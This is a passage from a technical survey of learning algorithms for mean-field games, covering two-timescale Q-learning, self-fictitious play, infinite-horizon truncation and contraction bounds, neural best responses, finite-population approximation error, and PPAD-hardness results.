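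In all three cases, players use a softmax policy, and costs and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to changes in the population. Every place must also be reachable from every other in one step, whatever the action. The crowd's effect on movement must be small compared with the lowest of these one-step transition probabilities. The beach example fails the reachability requirement unless we add a small chance of being moved to a random place.

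The strongest assumption is that the slower of the two processes has a single resting point and reaches it from any start. For the game, this means that all solutions of the equation for dμ/ds above, with softmax responses, must converge to the same μ. Angiuli and colleagues show that a contraction would guarantee this, but the contraction requires a lot of smoothing, so they leave convergence as an assumption to check for each game. The proof therefore justifies taking small steps on Q instead of solving each control problem completely, but it does not establish which games have a stable population process.

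Smoothing also biases the result. If the best action at each place earns at least δ more than any other, the bias is at most a constant times exp(−δ/τ), which vanishes quickly as the temperature τ falls. Equilibria that mix actions unevenly do not have such a gap. In the two-location game, the two rewards differ by only about 0.85τ at the smoothed equilibrium, so exp(−δ/τ) stays near 0.43 as τ falls, and the bound does not become small.

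*Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to many large groups that cooperate internally and compete with each other. This requires three timescales, because a group's own distribution changes with its policy while the rest of the population has to look almost constant.

### Self-fictitious play

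Bai and colleagues also learn from a single player, but have the player use a full best response at every moment. The player treats their own past positions as a sample of the population. In continuous time, the position X and the belief m follow

dXₜ = α(Xₜ; mₜ) dt + √2 dWₜ,

dmₜ = λ(δ(Xₜ) − mₜ) dt,

where W is random noise and α(x; m) is the velocity that minimises long-run average cost if the population's distribution is m. A position from s time units ago has weight λe^(−λs) in the belief, so the player's memory lasts about 1/λ. The method still requires solving a control problem for each new belief, but not simulating a population.

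The theorems apply to ergodic games on a torus where the cost of moving is smooth and strongly convex in velocity. The crowd affects costs only through a few averages Y, such as the mean of some function ℓ of position, and its contribution is the derivative of a convex function Φ(Y). This structure makes the game both potential and monotone, and it reduces the belief to a few numbers that follow dY = λ(ℓ(X) − Y) dt.

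Bai and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of position and belief converges exponentially fast to a unique limit from any start. They compare this limit with a distribution in which the beliefs are just as spread out but the position always follows the equilibrium distribution. The Wasserstein distance between the two, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other, is at most of order √λ.

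The square root comes from an argument about the average Y. Let y* be its equilibrium value, and let L(y) be the average of ℓ that a player would produce in the long run by best-responding to a fixed belief y. Bai and colleagues measure the error in the policy by the Lasry-Lions divergence, which for a single average equals

D(y) = (Φ′(y) − Φ′(y*)) · (y* − L(y)).

We can split the last bracket into (y* − y) + (y − L(y)). The part with y* − y is never positive because Φ is convex. Once the process has settled, the averages of Y and Φ(Y) no longer change. Their rates of change are proportional to ℓ(X) − Y and Φ′(Y)(ℓ(X) − Y), so both of these expressions average to zero. The part with y − L(y) would therefore also average to zero if L(Y) were ℓ(X). Replacing L(Y) with ℓ(X) introduces an error of only order λ, because the belief barely moves while the position settles. The average of D is thus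 at most of order λ. Since D behaves like a squared difference between policies, the policies differ by at most order √λ.

### Accuracy against speed

A linear-quadratic example on the whole line makes the error explicit. Moving at velocity α costs ½α², and being at x costs ½x² + Yx, where Y is the believed mean of the population. The best velocity is −(x + Y), and in equilibrium the positions have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under self-fictitious play, the belief also averages 0 but keeps fluctuating, with variance

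λ / (2(1 + λ)).

Its standard deviation is about 0.07 for λ = 0.01 and 0.007 for λ = 0.0001.

Bai and colleagues conclude from their example that the order √λ is sharp. It is sharp for the belief, and also for the policy, since the velocity is off by exactly Y. But the example does not show that it is sharp for the distance in their theorem, which compares two distributions with the same spread of beliefs. Their covariance formulas give only about 0.56λ for the root-mean-square version of that distance, and the version in the theorem cannot be larger.

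A smaller λ makes the belief more accurate, but the influence of its starting value fades more slowly. In this example, that influence decays at a rate of about 2λ when λ is small, so it takes about four times as long to fade if the belief's typical error is halved. The general theorem guarantees only a much slower rate, about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for λ = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁻²⁶ for λ = 0.01 if the constant M in its formula is 1. Bai and colleagues use the theorem mainly to show that a unique long-run distribution exists.

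They simulated the example with λ between 1 and 0.01, running it for 30 time units at the largest value and 600 at the smallest. The combined error in position and belief fell like λ^0.44. They attribute the difference from an exponent of 1/2 to numerical error, but the exact formulas also give a lower exponent, about 0.47, over this range because λ = 1 is not small. In a second test, on a circle, the distribution of positions was accurate even for large λ, while the belief and the policy were accurate only for small λ.

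In the linear-quadratic example, a learning rate that falls like 1/t would remove the permanent error, and the spread of the belief would shrink like 1/√t, but the theorems cover only constant rates.

In Mouzouni's earlier scheme, players continuously best-respond to the population's current distribution, so there is no belief to average. The distribution still changes gradually because players take time to move. In the linear-quadratic example, the population's mean halves about every 0.35 time units, while the belief in self-fictitious play with λ = 0.01 takes about 34 time units to halve. Mouzouni's scheme also leaves no permanent error. However, its proof requires the population to start close to equilibrium, and players must know the population's distribution at every moment. Self-fictitious play converges from any start and uses only the player's own path.

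## Infinite horizon with a population that changes over time

In the stationary games of the last two sections, a solution is one policy and one distribution. When the game never ends and the population keeps changing from a given initial distribution m₀, a solution is an infinite sequence of policies and distributions. This version is the hardest of the three to compute because the policy at each time step depends on all future distributions, and the distribution depends on all past policies. Even one exact iteration of fictitious play requires an infinite calculation and produces an infinite sequence of averages.

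The computation is a bigger obstacle than the convergence proof. For monotone games in which the crowd does not affect movement, the finite-horizon proof mainly requires a finite total reward, which discounting ensures. Fictitious play on infinite flows would therefore have the same bound, E(1)/s, although no computer could run this idealised version.

### Starting away from the stationary distribution

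A stationary equilibrium (π, μ) describes the population at all times only if the initial distribution m₀ equals μ. From any other m₀, π produces a different flow and may not be a best response to it.

Suppose players repeat the two-location game forever. At each step, they receive the reward for their current location and then stay or switch without penalty. If 70% of them are at A and everybody always stays, this is a stationary equilibrium, because the reward is −0.3 at both locations. But if everybody starts at A and always stays, the reward is −0.6 at A and 0 at B. A player who switches after the first step then gains 0.6 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the total discounted gain is 0.6γ/(1 − γ) = 11.4. In an equilibrium from this start, 30% of the players switch to B after the first step, and the shares then stay constant.

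Under another stationary policy, each player moves to A with probability 0.7 at every step, regardless of their current location, and the population reaches the right shares after one step from any start. Both policies belong to stationary equilibria with the same distribution, so solving the stationary game does not determine which one to use.

### Cutting the game off after T steps

Discounting makes distant rewards unimportant, so we can solve the first T steps and ignore the rest. Suppose every reward lies between −R and R, and we have an ε-equilibrium of the first T steps, meaning no player can gain more than ε by deviating during those steps. We then continue the policy in any way after step T.

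What players do later cannot change the population's earlier distributions, so a deviating player still gains at most ε during the first T steps. From step T onwards, the deviating player earns at most

γᵀR + γᵀ⁺¹R + … = γᵀR/(1 − γ),

and a player who follows the policy earns at least the negative of this amount. The exploitability in the infinite game is therefore at most

ε + 2γᵀR/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.95 and R = 1, the second term is 40 × 0.95ᵀ, which first falls below 0.01 at T = 162. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 45 more steps. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy requires 986 steps. On the seven-place beach, a horizon of 162 steps involves 3,402 action probabilities and 1,134 population shares, which is still a small problem.

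If the truncated game is monotone and the crowd does not affect movement, continuous-time fictitious play makes ε at most E(1)/s. Total rewards lie between −20 and 20 when γ = 0.95, so E(1) is at most 40. At learning time s = 4,000, ε is at most 0.01, and the exploitability in the infinite game is below 0.02. Hadikhanloo and Silva's theorem shows that the discrete algorithm also converges if best responses are unique, but it gives no rate.

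The policy and the population can both be far from equilibrium even when exploitability is small. Suppose players start between two corridors and reach the end of either one at step 162. The left corridor leads to a room with a reward of 1 per step forever, and the reward is zero everywhere else. In the infinite game, everybody goes left at equilibrium. In the game cut off at T = 162, neither corridor gives any reward, so sending everybody right is an exact equilibrium. That policy puts every player in the wrong place from step 1 onwards, but its exploitability in the infinite game is 0.95¹⁶²/0.05 ≈ 0.005.

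### What happens as the horizon grows

For any fixed pair of corridors, the problem disappears once T is large enough for players to take the prize into account. Aydın and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their 2025 paper and its 2026 revision. They take an equilibrium for each horizon T and extend it to an infinite flow by repeating its last policy and distribution. If a sequence of these flows converges as T grows, the limit is an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game.

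At least one such limit exists because we can first choose horizons for which the distribution of states and actions at step 0 converges, then choose among these so that the distribution at step 1 also converges, and so on. The theorem assumes that states and actions form compact sets and that costs and transition probabilities vary continuously. A further condition limits how fast these costs and probabilities change with a player's state. With finitely many states, any γ below 1 satisfies the discounting part of this condition.

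For games with finitely many states and actions, the result also follows from the truncation bound. An exact equilibrium of the first T steps has exploitability at most 2γᵀR/(1 − γ) in the infinite game, and this bound tends to zero as T grows. With discounting, exploitability varies continuously with the policy, so any limit of these equilibria has exploitability zero.

The theorem doesn't require monotonicity or a contraction, but it gives no convergence rate. If the infinite-horizon game has several equilibria, different sequences of horizons may lead to different ones. If the equilibrium is unique, the finite-horizon equilibria converge to it, but only at each time step separately, and later steps may need much longer horizons.

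### When the population settles down

An infinite-horizon equilibrium may approach a stationary one over time. Aydın and colleagues prove that if the joint distribution of places and actions converges, its limit is a stationary equilibrium. The proof drops everything before step k. The remaining steps still form an equilibrium, starting from the distribution at step k, and as k grows they approach a flow that no longer changes. If each stationary equilibrium distribution has only one optimal policy, it is enough for the population's distribution over places to converge.

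The population may also oscillate forever, as in Light's example without choices. The same happens if there are two places and everybody has to switch at every step. An uneven split then reverses each time, and this is the only equilibrium from that start because the players have no choices. Solving the game over a longer horizon only reproduces more of the oscillation.

Even when the population settles, we have to choose the right steps of a finite game to look at. Aydın and colleagues first choose a late enough step t, then a horizon T that may have to be much longer. This keeps t away from the end of the game, where behaviour is distorted. On the beach, for example, nobody walks at the last step, because they would incur the penalty for moving and never benefit from the move.

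Aydın and colleagues apply this to models fitted to finite simulations. Suppose the equilibria of the real game and the model are within Wasserstein distance ε of each other for all sufficiently long horizons. If both games converge to stationary equilibria, those equilibria are less than 3ε apart. A model that matches long finite games can therefore also predict the steady state.

### Contraction conditions for each horizon

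Simply repeating smoothed best responses can converge without monotonicity if the crowd's influence is weak enough. Aydın and colleagues compare the conditions for finite and infinite horizons in regularised games with finitely many states and actions. Each repetition computes smoothed best responses to the forecast flow, then moves the forecast distribution at every step t forward one step to give the new distribution at t + 1.

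Let eₜ be the total variation distance between two forecasts at step t, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. The initial distribution is known, so e₀ = 0. After one repetition, the new distance at step t is at most

(K + B) eₜ₋₁ + B(γeₜ + γ²eₜ₊₁ + γ³eₜ₊₂ + …).

K limits how much of an error carries over from one step to the next. B limits how strongly players change their policies in response to the current and future crowd, and stronger regularisation makes B smaller.

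If two forecasts differ by the same amount at every step, the bound multiplies this amount by K + B/(1 − γ). When this factor is below 1, repetition reduces the largest error over all time steps and converges, even with an infinite horizon. Stationary games have the same condition. Aydın and colleagues prove that, when distance is the largest error, their comparison cannot give a weaker condition for the infinite horizon.

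For a finite horizon, it can. They write the inequalities for all time steps as a matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the contraction factor in a suitably weighted distance. This factor rises with the horizon towards

γ(√(K + B) + √B)²,

so plain repetition converges for every finite horizon if this limit is below 1.

We can obtain the same limit by dividing the error at step t by wᵗ for some positive number w. If w is below 1/γ, the inequality above shows that one repetition multiplies the largest weighted error by at most

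(K + B)/w + γB/(1 − γw).

The best choice is w = √(K + B) / (γ(√(K + B) + √B)), which gives exactly the limit above.

Aydın and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9833, K = 0.6 and B = 0.01. The finite-horizon factor never exceeds 0.763, so 26 repetitions reduce the weighted error at least a thousandfold. The infinite-horizon criterion, however, is 0.6 + 0.01/0.0167 ≈ 1.199, which is above the limit of 1.

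Every finite horizon contracts by the same factor, but the infinite horizon does not, because the weights on the errors grow over time. The best w is about 0.90, so an error counts about 11% more than an equal error one step earlier. Over 162 steps, the weights grow more than ten-million-fold. We may therefore need about 60 repetitions before the bound guarantees that the largest unweighted error has fallen at all. This delay is proportional to the horizon, so with an infinite horizon the guarantee never takes effect.

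If w is at least 1, the weights do not grow, and we can use them for the infinite horizon too. The condition for this is

√(K + B) / (√(K + B) + √B) ≥ γ.

Aydın and colleagues assume the strict version of this inequality. They use it with the finite-horizon condition to prove that the infinite-horizon equilibrium is unique, even in some games where K + B/(1 − γ) is above 1. A proof using the weighted distance is shorter and also establishes that plain repetition converges at every time step.

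The game in which everybody switches places is a simple case of this, with K = 1 and B = 0. The distribution at step 0 is known, so the first repetition makes step 1 exact, the second makes step 2 exact, and so on. Each step eventually becomes exact, but the largest error may never fall because errors remain at later steps.

The table compares the conditions in the example above and in a second one from the same paper.

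| Setting | Condition for convergence | K = 0.6, B = 0.01, γ = 0.9833 | K = 1, B = 0.04, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finite horizon | γ(√(K + B) + √B)² < 1 | Holds (0.763) | Holds (0.149) |
| Stationary, or infinite horizon with the largest error as distance | K + B/(1 − γ) < 1 | Fails (1.199) | Fails (1.044) |
| Infinite horizon with weighted errors | First condition, and √(K + B)/(√(K + B) + √B) ≥ γ | Fails (0.886 < 0.983) | Holds (0.836 ≥ 0.1) |

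These are sufficient conditions, so repetition may still converge where they fail.

### Applying the conditions to the beach

The proof by Aydın and colleagues gives K = 3K₁/2 + B/2, where K₁ bounds how much the next-state probabilities vary with a player's state and action and with the population. (Their printed definition divides the second term by 1 − γ, but the proof works without this division.) On the seven-place beach, the two ends are again so far apart that K₁ is at least 2 and K is at least 3. Both the finite-horizon and the stationary condition therefore fail at γ = 0.95, however weak the crowd effect is.

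This formula is too pessimistic for the beach because it allows for crowd effects on movement. Without those effects, the total variation distance between two populations following the same policy cannot grow, so we can take K = 1. The stationary condition still fails, but at γ = 0.95 the finite-horizon condition and the weighted condition for the infinite horizon both hold if B is below about 0.0007. Plain repetition would then converge, but unless the crowd effect is very weak, making B this small takes strong regularisation, which moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game.

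### Averaging in the borderline case

If the contraction factor for a finite horizon is exactly 1, plain repetition may cycle. Aydın and colleagues prove that the iterates converge to an equilibrium of the regularised game if each new flow enters an average with a constant learning rate strictly between 0 and 1. Since the contraction factor rises with the horizon T, it can equal 1 for at most one value of T.

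The proof uses Shiro Ishikawa's 1976 theorem about maps that never increase distances. That theorem also allows shrinking learning rates if their sum is infinite, so it covers the classical rate 1/(k + 1). There is no corresponding result for the infinite horizon, because the weights used in the proof may not exist there.

When the factor is below 1, plain repetition has the better guarantee. With a factor of 0.763, it needs 9 repetitions to reduce the weighted error tenfold. Under the classical learning rate, the same argument only guarantees that the error falls like k^(−0.24), so reducing it tenfold could multiply the number of iterations by about 17,000. Averaging is worthwhile when plain repetition might not converge, but it can greatly slow an iteration that already converges.

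### How far a finite horizon is from the infinite one

Under the conditions for their uniqueness result, Aydın and colleagues also bound the distance between the finite- and infinite-horizon equilibria at step t. Up to constants and a factor that grows no faster than T, the bound is

wᵗ · γ^(εT),

where w is the best weight from before and ε is any positive number for which γ^(−ε) is below w. If we choose ε close to its upper limit, the bound is roughly w^(−(T − t)). The error at a given step therefore depends on how far it is from the end of the truncated game. In the second example in the table, w is about 8.4, so each additional step in the horizon reduces the bound to roughly an eighth. This is the kind of guarantee that the truncation bound could not give, because it applies to the population itself.

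If q = K + B/(1 − γ) is also below 1, the infinite-horizon equilibrium approaches the unique stationary equilibrium at least as fast as qᵗ. Together, the two results imply that the finite game's equilibrium at step t differs from the stationary equilibrium by at most about qᵗ + w^(−(T − t)), up to the same constants and factor.

Neither result covers the example with γ = 0.9833. Plain repetition solves that game for every finite horizon, and the solutions have low exploitability in the infinite-horizon game when T is large. But these bounds do not show that the infinite-horizon equilibrium is unique or how quickly the finite-horizon equilibria approach it.

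The paper's only numerical experiment computes the matrix's largest eigenvalue for different horizons and compares it with the simpler bound K + B/(1 − γ). This supports the calculation of the contraction factor but does not test a learning algorithm on a game.

### An earlier iteration on infinite flows

*Approximate Equilibrium Computation for Discrete-Time Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*, by uz Zaman, Zhang and colleagues (2020), analysed fixed-point iteration for one class of infinite-horizon games with a changing population. Aydın and colleagues, whose paper came five years later and shares an author, Başar, are therefore too broad in saying that nobody had studied this iteration for any such game.

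In the 2020 model, a player's state is a number z, and choosing a control u changes it to az + bu plus random noise. The cost at each step is c_z(z − z̄ₜ)² + c_u u², where z̄ₜ is the population's mean state. Players want to stay close to the mean, so the game is not monotone.

The best control at step t depends on a weighted sum of all future means. In general, a computer cannot evaluate this infinite sum exactly, but the sum has a simple formula if the means eventually form a geometric sequence. uz Zaman and colleagues prove that if each mean from step τ onwards is r times the previous one, then after one repetition the same is true from step τ + 1 onwards, with the same r. If the first guess is geometric from the start, then k + 2 numbers describe the whole infinite path after k repetitions.

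They also give a condition under which each repetition multiplies the largest error over all time steps by at most a fixed contraction factor below 1. In their example, this factor is 0.9305, the initial mean is 20, and the first guess is that the mean shrinks by 40% per step. Solving the equilibrium equation directly shows that the true mean shrinks by about 8.4% per step, so the first guess is wrong by up to 11.5. The contraction factor alone guarantees an accuracy of 0.005 only after 108 repetitions, but the algorithm reached it in 40.

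This game is unusually easy because the population's means at equilibrium form a geometric sequence, so we only need to find one ratio. The method relies on linear movement and quadratic costs, and does not carry over directly to games like the beach game. The algorithm in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Mean Field Games* (2020) is for a finite horizon, so the paper is not another counterexample, despite its title.

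### The turnpike property

The turnpike property is the tendency of long finite games to stay near a steady state except at the two ends, much as a driver on a long journey uses local roads only to reach and leave the motorway. In its exponential form, the distance from the steady state at time t is at most

C(e^(−ωt) + e^(−ω(T − t)))

for some positive constants C and ω. With ω = 0.1 and T = 200, the bound is about 0.00009C halfway through the game. The bound that Aydın and colleagues obtain by combining their two results has the same shape, with one term for the start and another for the end.

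Bai and colleagues explain that, under suitable assumptions, a player's lowest possible total cost over a long horizon T is close to δT + u(x). The constant δ is the average cost per unit of time in the steady state, and u(x) adjusts for the player's starting position x.

Bai and colleagues cite two sets of conditions for the property in continuous-time games with individual noise. The first is Lasry-Lions monotonicity, under which earlier work proved the exponential form. The second is weak interaction between players combined with strong ergodicity, which means roughly that a player's starting state soon has little effect.

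In discrete time, monotonicity alone does not guarantee that the population settles down. The game in which everybody has to switch places becomes monotone if we add a crowding penalty, but the population still alternates forever because there is no noise to mix the players and they cannot respond to the penalty.

The results that Bai and colleagues cite also concern a different steady state from the one in Aydın and colleagues' results. A long game without discounting stays close to the average-reward equilibrium. With discounting, if the population settles, it approaches the discounted stationary equilibrium. The two equilibria can differ noticeably when γ is well below 1.

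If the population does settle, one long finite game can approximate the whole infinite horizon. Aydın and colleagues show that the joint distribution of places and actions at a single step of the finite game, far enough from both ends, approximates all sufficiently late steps of the infinite-horizon equilibrium. We can therefore follow the finite-horizon policies up to such a step and then keep using the policy from that step. In the beach example, repeating the policy from the last step instead would leave everyone standing still forever.

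## Learned best responses and finite numbers of agents

Most of the theorems so far assume exact best responses and an infinite population. A learning algorithm only finds approximate best responses, and real populations are finite. Both differences add errors whose size depends on the game.

### How errors in best responses add up

Suppose a learning algorithm returns a policy that earns ℓ less than a best response to the current average. Such errors do little harm in the two-location game. If ℓ is at most 0.02, the algorithm can pick the wrong location only while the two rewards differ by at most 0.02, which happens when the share at A is between 0.69 and 0.71. Even if it always picks wrongly in this range, the average ends up near one edge, with an exploitability of about 0.006 or 0.014.

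In other games, it also matters where the errors send people. To see why, we can repeat the finite-horizon calculation for monotone games with an exact best-response flow β and a learned one β̂. The average μ̄ now moves towards β̂. Since β̂ earns ℓ less than the maximum, the averaged policy catches up more slowly, and the term −E/s becomes −(E − ℓ)/s. Monotonicity still ensures that the sum containing β̂ − μ̄ is not positive, but there is an extra sum containing β − β̂. Rewards change at a rate of order 1/s, so this extra sum is at most C · D/s, where D is the distance between the two flows. Multiplying by s gives

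(d/ds)(s · E) ≤ ℓ + C · D.

Exploitability is therefore at most E(1)/s plus roughly the average of ℓ + C · D over the run. Each past error contributes less to this average as the run continues, but a persistent error keeps the average from falling to zero.

Elie, Pérolat and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games*, prove the corresponding result for the discrete algorithm:

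Eₖ ≤ C/k + (1/k) Σ (ℓᵢ + C · Dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the iterations so far. (Their proof adds up errors of order 1/i, which gives (log k)/k instead of C/k, but this does not affect convergence.) They assume a finite horizon, a strictly monotone reward with separate private and crowd parts, and players who choose their own displacement without noise. The private reward also has to curve strongly enough in the action to make the best response unique.

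This bound is hard to apply because reinforcement learning usually controls ℓ but not D. For example, two routes to work may take almost the same time but put drivers on different roads. Elie and colleagues therefore give a second bound, which replaces Dᵢ with the distance between successive learned responses but multiplies each loss ℓᵢ by i + 1 before averaging. With a loss of 0.01 in each of 100 iterations, the losses contribute 0.01 to the first bound and about 0.52 to the second.

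Convergence under the first bound requires both ℓ and D to tend to zero. Under the second, it requires k · ℓₖ to tend to zero and the learned response to vary continuously with the average.

Meeting the second condition takes many learning steps. Elie and colleagues consider speedy Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to reach accuracy ε with high probability. If the error at iteration k has to fall slightly faster than 1/k, iteration 100 needs more than 10,000 times as many steps as iteration 1. The guarantee requires a table with finitely many states and actions, and it does not establish that the response is continuous. Regularisation would make the optimal policy unique and continuous, but it would bias the equilibrium.

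Exploitability is an average over players, so it can be small even when a few players have much to gain. Elie and colleagues show that if exploitability is at most ε², at least a share 1 − ε of the players can gain no more than ε. For example, with an exploitability of 0.01, at least 90% of players can gain no more than 0.1.

They tested the method on a circle where players prefer some places and avoid crowds. They computed each best response with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a neural-network method, using 30,000 trajectories of 300 steps. After each of 90 iterations, they added 3,000 longer trajectories to a store of past behaviour and estimated the population's density from it. Errors in both the density and the policy fell over the run. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because players move with noise and the horizon is infinite. The errors would not reach zero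 even with perfect learning, because the experiment used a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and the exact solution used for comparison is for continuous time without discounting.

### Why averaging neural networks is awkward

When policies are stored in tables, we can average past policies using the visit-weighted formula. Averaging the weights of neural networks generally does not work, because very different weights can represent the same policy. Suppose a network computes a velocity w₂ · w₁ · x from a position x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the velocity x, but their average, (0, 0), gives a velocity of zero at every position.

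The usual remedy is to train a new network on examples of past behaviour. After each iteration, we simulate the latest best response and store the time, place and action at every step. If each past policy contributes equally many trajectories, the fraction of stored examples at place x and time t that use action a approximates the averaged policy π̄ₜ(a | x). A policy contributes more examples at places it visits more often, so the stored examples already include the visit weights. We can then discard the old networks but must keep the examples.

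In *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to finite-horizon games with continuous states and actions and a changing population. They compute best responses with soft actor-critic or proximal policy optimization (PPO), two standard reinforcement-learning methods. They train a second network to represent the averaged policy by maximising the probability it assigns to the stored actions.

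This network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each time and place, which limits the averages it can represent. If half of the stored velocities at some place are −1 and half are +1, the best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 38% of players would choose a velocity between −0.5 and 0.5, which none of the past policies used. The fitted policy can send people through the middle of the lake, just as averaging the controls can. A distribution with several peaks would avoid this.

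### Learning the population's density

When rewards depend on the density at a player's exact location, simulated positions are not enough to compute them. A common solution is to spread each position over a small neighbourhood, but this changes the game. For example, suppose the population is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1 and we smooth it with a normal kernel of the same width. The estimated density at the peak is about 29% too low, and a crowding penalty of log μ(x) is too low by 0.35.

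Magnino and colleagues instead train a conditional normalizing flow, a network that turns samples z from a simple distribution p₀ into positions x = f(z, t). Because f is invertible for every time t, we can calculate the density as

p(x | t) = p₀(f⁻¹(x, t)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(x, t)/∂x|.

The determinant accounts for the effect of stretching on density. In one dimension, doubling the population's width halves its density. Training maximises the probability of positions sampled from past behaviour, so the flow learns the average population without storing a distribution for each iteration.

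They built the algorithm in three stages. The simplest version keeps all past best responses and simulates the population by drawing one of them for each player, but it yields neither a single equilibrium policy nor a density. Adding the policy network provides the policy, and adding the normalizing flow provides the density. They tested the method on three games of increasing complexity and report that the flow made sampling the population about ten times as efficient as in the methods they compared it with. This matters in evaluation, where they would otherwise have to simulate many trajectories whenever the reward requires a density.

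The flow-matching method that Yu and colleagues introduced in December 2025 replaces full best responses with small improvements to the paths of simulated particles. When several particles pass through the same place at the same time, the network trained on their velocities predicts the average velocity. This averaging preserves the population's distribution at every time, for the same reason that weighting by visits does in finite games.

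Averaging velocities also reduces the effort of moving, which depends on squared velocity. Suppose two groups start at opposite ends of a line and swap places. Their average velocity is zero where they meet, so under the learned velocities each group turns back instead of crossing. The same number of people are at each place at each time as before, but their mean squared velocity is lower because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

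Yu and colleagues applied the method to translating images from one type to another, treating this as transporting a population in a high-dimensional space. They also prove that the method converges sublinearly to a stationary point without the convexity assumptions they used to prove a linear rate. This result also holds only when the crowd does not affect costs.

### Comparing learned and exact best responses

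Large experiments make it hard to tell whether an error comes from fictitious play or from the method that computes best responses. *Bench-MFG* separates the two by running the same outer algorithm on the one-bar beach with PPO, deep Q-learning (DQN) and exact best responses. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while PPO adjusts action probabilities directly and limits each change. In all three cases, Magnino and colleagues calculate exploitability from the known rules of the game, so errors in estimating it do not affect the comparison.

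All three methods reached similar final exploitability, but their paths and variability during training differed. This is encouraging because Perrin and colleagues found that Q-learning slowed convergence in their 2020 experiments. But a beach with seven places and three actions has only 21 values to learn, few enough to fit in a small table. Magnino and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it does not show how PPO or DQN would perform in games too large for exact methods.

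### From infinitely many players to N

Suppose we give the policy from an exact mean-field equilibrium to N players. The share of players at each place now fluctuates randomly, and each player slightly affects it. How much could one player gain by deviating?

In the two-location game with N players, we can calculate how much a player gains by deviating from the equilibrium policy. If each of the other players goes to A with probability 0.7, a player who goes to A expects −0.3 − 0.3/N and one who goes to B expects −0.3 − 0.7/N. The 1/N terms appear because a player adds to the crowd at their own location. Always choosing A therefore gains 0.12/N over the equilibrium policy, which is 0.0012 for 100 players.

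The gain is this small because rewards are linear in the shares, so random fluctuations cancel on average. They do not cancel when rewards have a kink. Suppose B always gives reward 0, while A gives 0.7 − m when its share m exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. In the limit, it is an equilibrium for each player to choose A with probability 0.7. With N players, the share at A exceeds 0.7 about half the time, so a player who always chooses B instead gains about 0.13/√N on average.

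Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, prove a bound of order 1/√N for finite-horizon games with finitely many states and actions. They assume only that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to changes in the population. If L limits how strongly the next distribution reacts to the current one under a fixed policy, one player can gain at most a constant times

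T² (1 − Lᵀ) / ((1 − L)√N), or T³/√N if L = 1.

The 1/√N comes from random sampling. At each time step, the actual shares differ from their expected values by an amount of this order, and the difference carries over to the next step multiplied by at most L. The proof adds up the effects of these differences on rewards and on the deviating player's movements.

If the crowd does not affect movement, we can take L = 1, as we did with K in the beach example. If the horizon doubles, we then need at most 64 times as many players to keep the same bound. If L is greater than 1, the number of players needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

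The same proof covers learned policies. If a policy has exploitability δ in the mean-field game, its exploitability among N players is at most 2δ + C₁/√N + C₂/N, where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game and its horizon. So once δ is well below C₁/√N, further iterations of fictitious play barely improve the guarantee for the finite population.

### When the approximation breaks down

The exponential dependence on the horizon is not just a weakness of the proof. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which the population repeatedly splits between a left and a right side. Each player is more likely to go next to whichever side was fuller, regardless of the actions they take.

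An even split stays even forever if there are infinitely many players, but with N players the initial split is typically off by about 1/√N. This imbalance grows at least like 5ʰ/√N after h rounds of two steps each. For a million players, √N is 1,000, so after four or five rounds the imbalance is as large as the population, and soon everyone is on the same side.

The mean-field equilibrium policy is designed for an even split and does badly after the initial imbalance. Unless the number of players N is at least of order 2ᵀ, where T is the horizon, one player can gain an amount proportional to T by deviating. For T = 40, 2ᵀ is about a trillion. Good policies for the finite game exist. Yardim and colleagues' proof suggests that a different policy, which does not change with time, has an exploitability per step of at most order (log N)/T. The mean-field calculation misses this policy because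 it ignores the initial imbalance.

Discounting has a similar effect in stationary games. If two populations following the same policy never move further apart, one player can gain at most a constant times (1 − γ)⁻³/√N by deviating. For γ = 0.95, the factor (1 − γ)⁻³ is 8,000, so the bound may be informative only for very large populations. For every γ above about 0.71, Yardim and colleagues construct games without this condition in which the possible gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). For γ = 0.95, this lower bound is of order N^(−0.074), so halving it takes about 12,000 times as many players.

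These examples all rely on the crowd affecting movement. This also invalidates the finite-horizon proof of fictitious play, so games in which crowds block roads or spread infections need separate checks on both the algorithm and the approximation.

### Games that are hard to solve

Yardim and colleagues also ask whether any efficient algorithm can solve mean-field games in general. They use the complexity class PPAD, which contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Its hardest problems are called PPAD-complete, and most researchers believe no algorithm solves them in time polynomial in the size of the input.

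For finite horizons, computing an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two time steps and movement that does not depend on the crowd. If rewards can combine population shares using basic arithmetic, maxima and minima, this holds when the required accuracy is some fixed constant divided by the number of states. If rewards must be linear in the shares, the problem is still PPAD-complete when the required accuracy ε is part of the input, but this result does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

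The proof for linear rewards turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half of the population starts in the role of player 1 and half in the role of player 2. In the first step, each agent moves to a state that represents one of their role's strategies. In the second step, they receive the average payoff of that strategy against the other half. An equilibrium of the mean-field game therefore gives an equilibrium of the two-player game.

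This construction also produces mean-field games in which fictitious play fails. Applied to Shapley's three-strategy game, it gives a mean-field game with eight states and two time steps. Each half of the population best-responds to the other half's average, as the two players do in Shapley's game, so the averages again fail to converge.

In stationary games where agents' transitions depend on the population distribution, finding the long-run distribution of even a fixed policy is PPAD-complete. A single iteration of fictitious play in such a game may therefore be intractable, whether or not the iterations converge.

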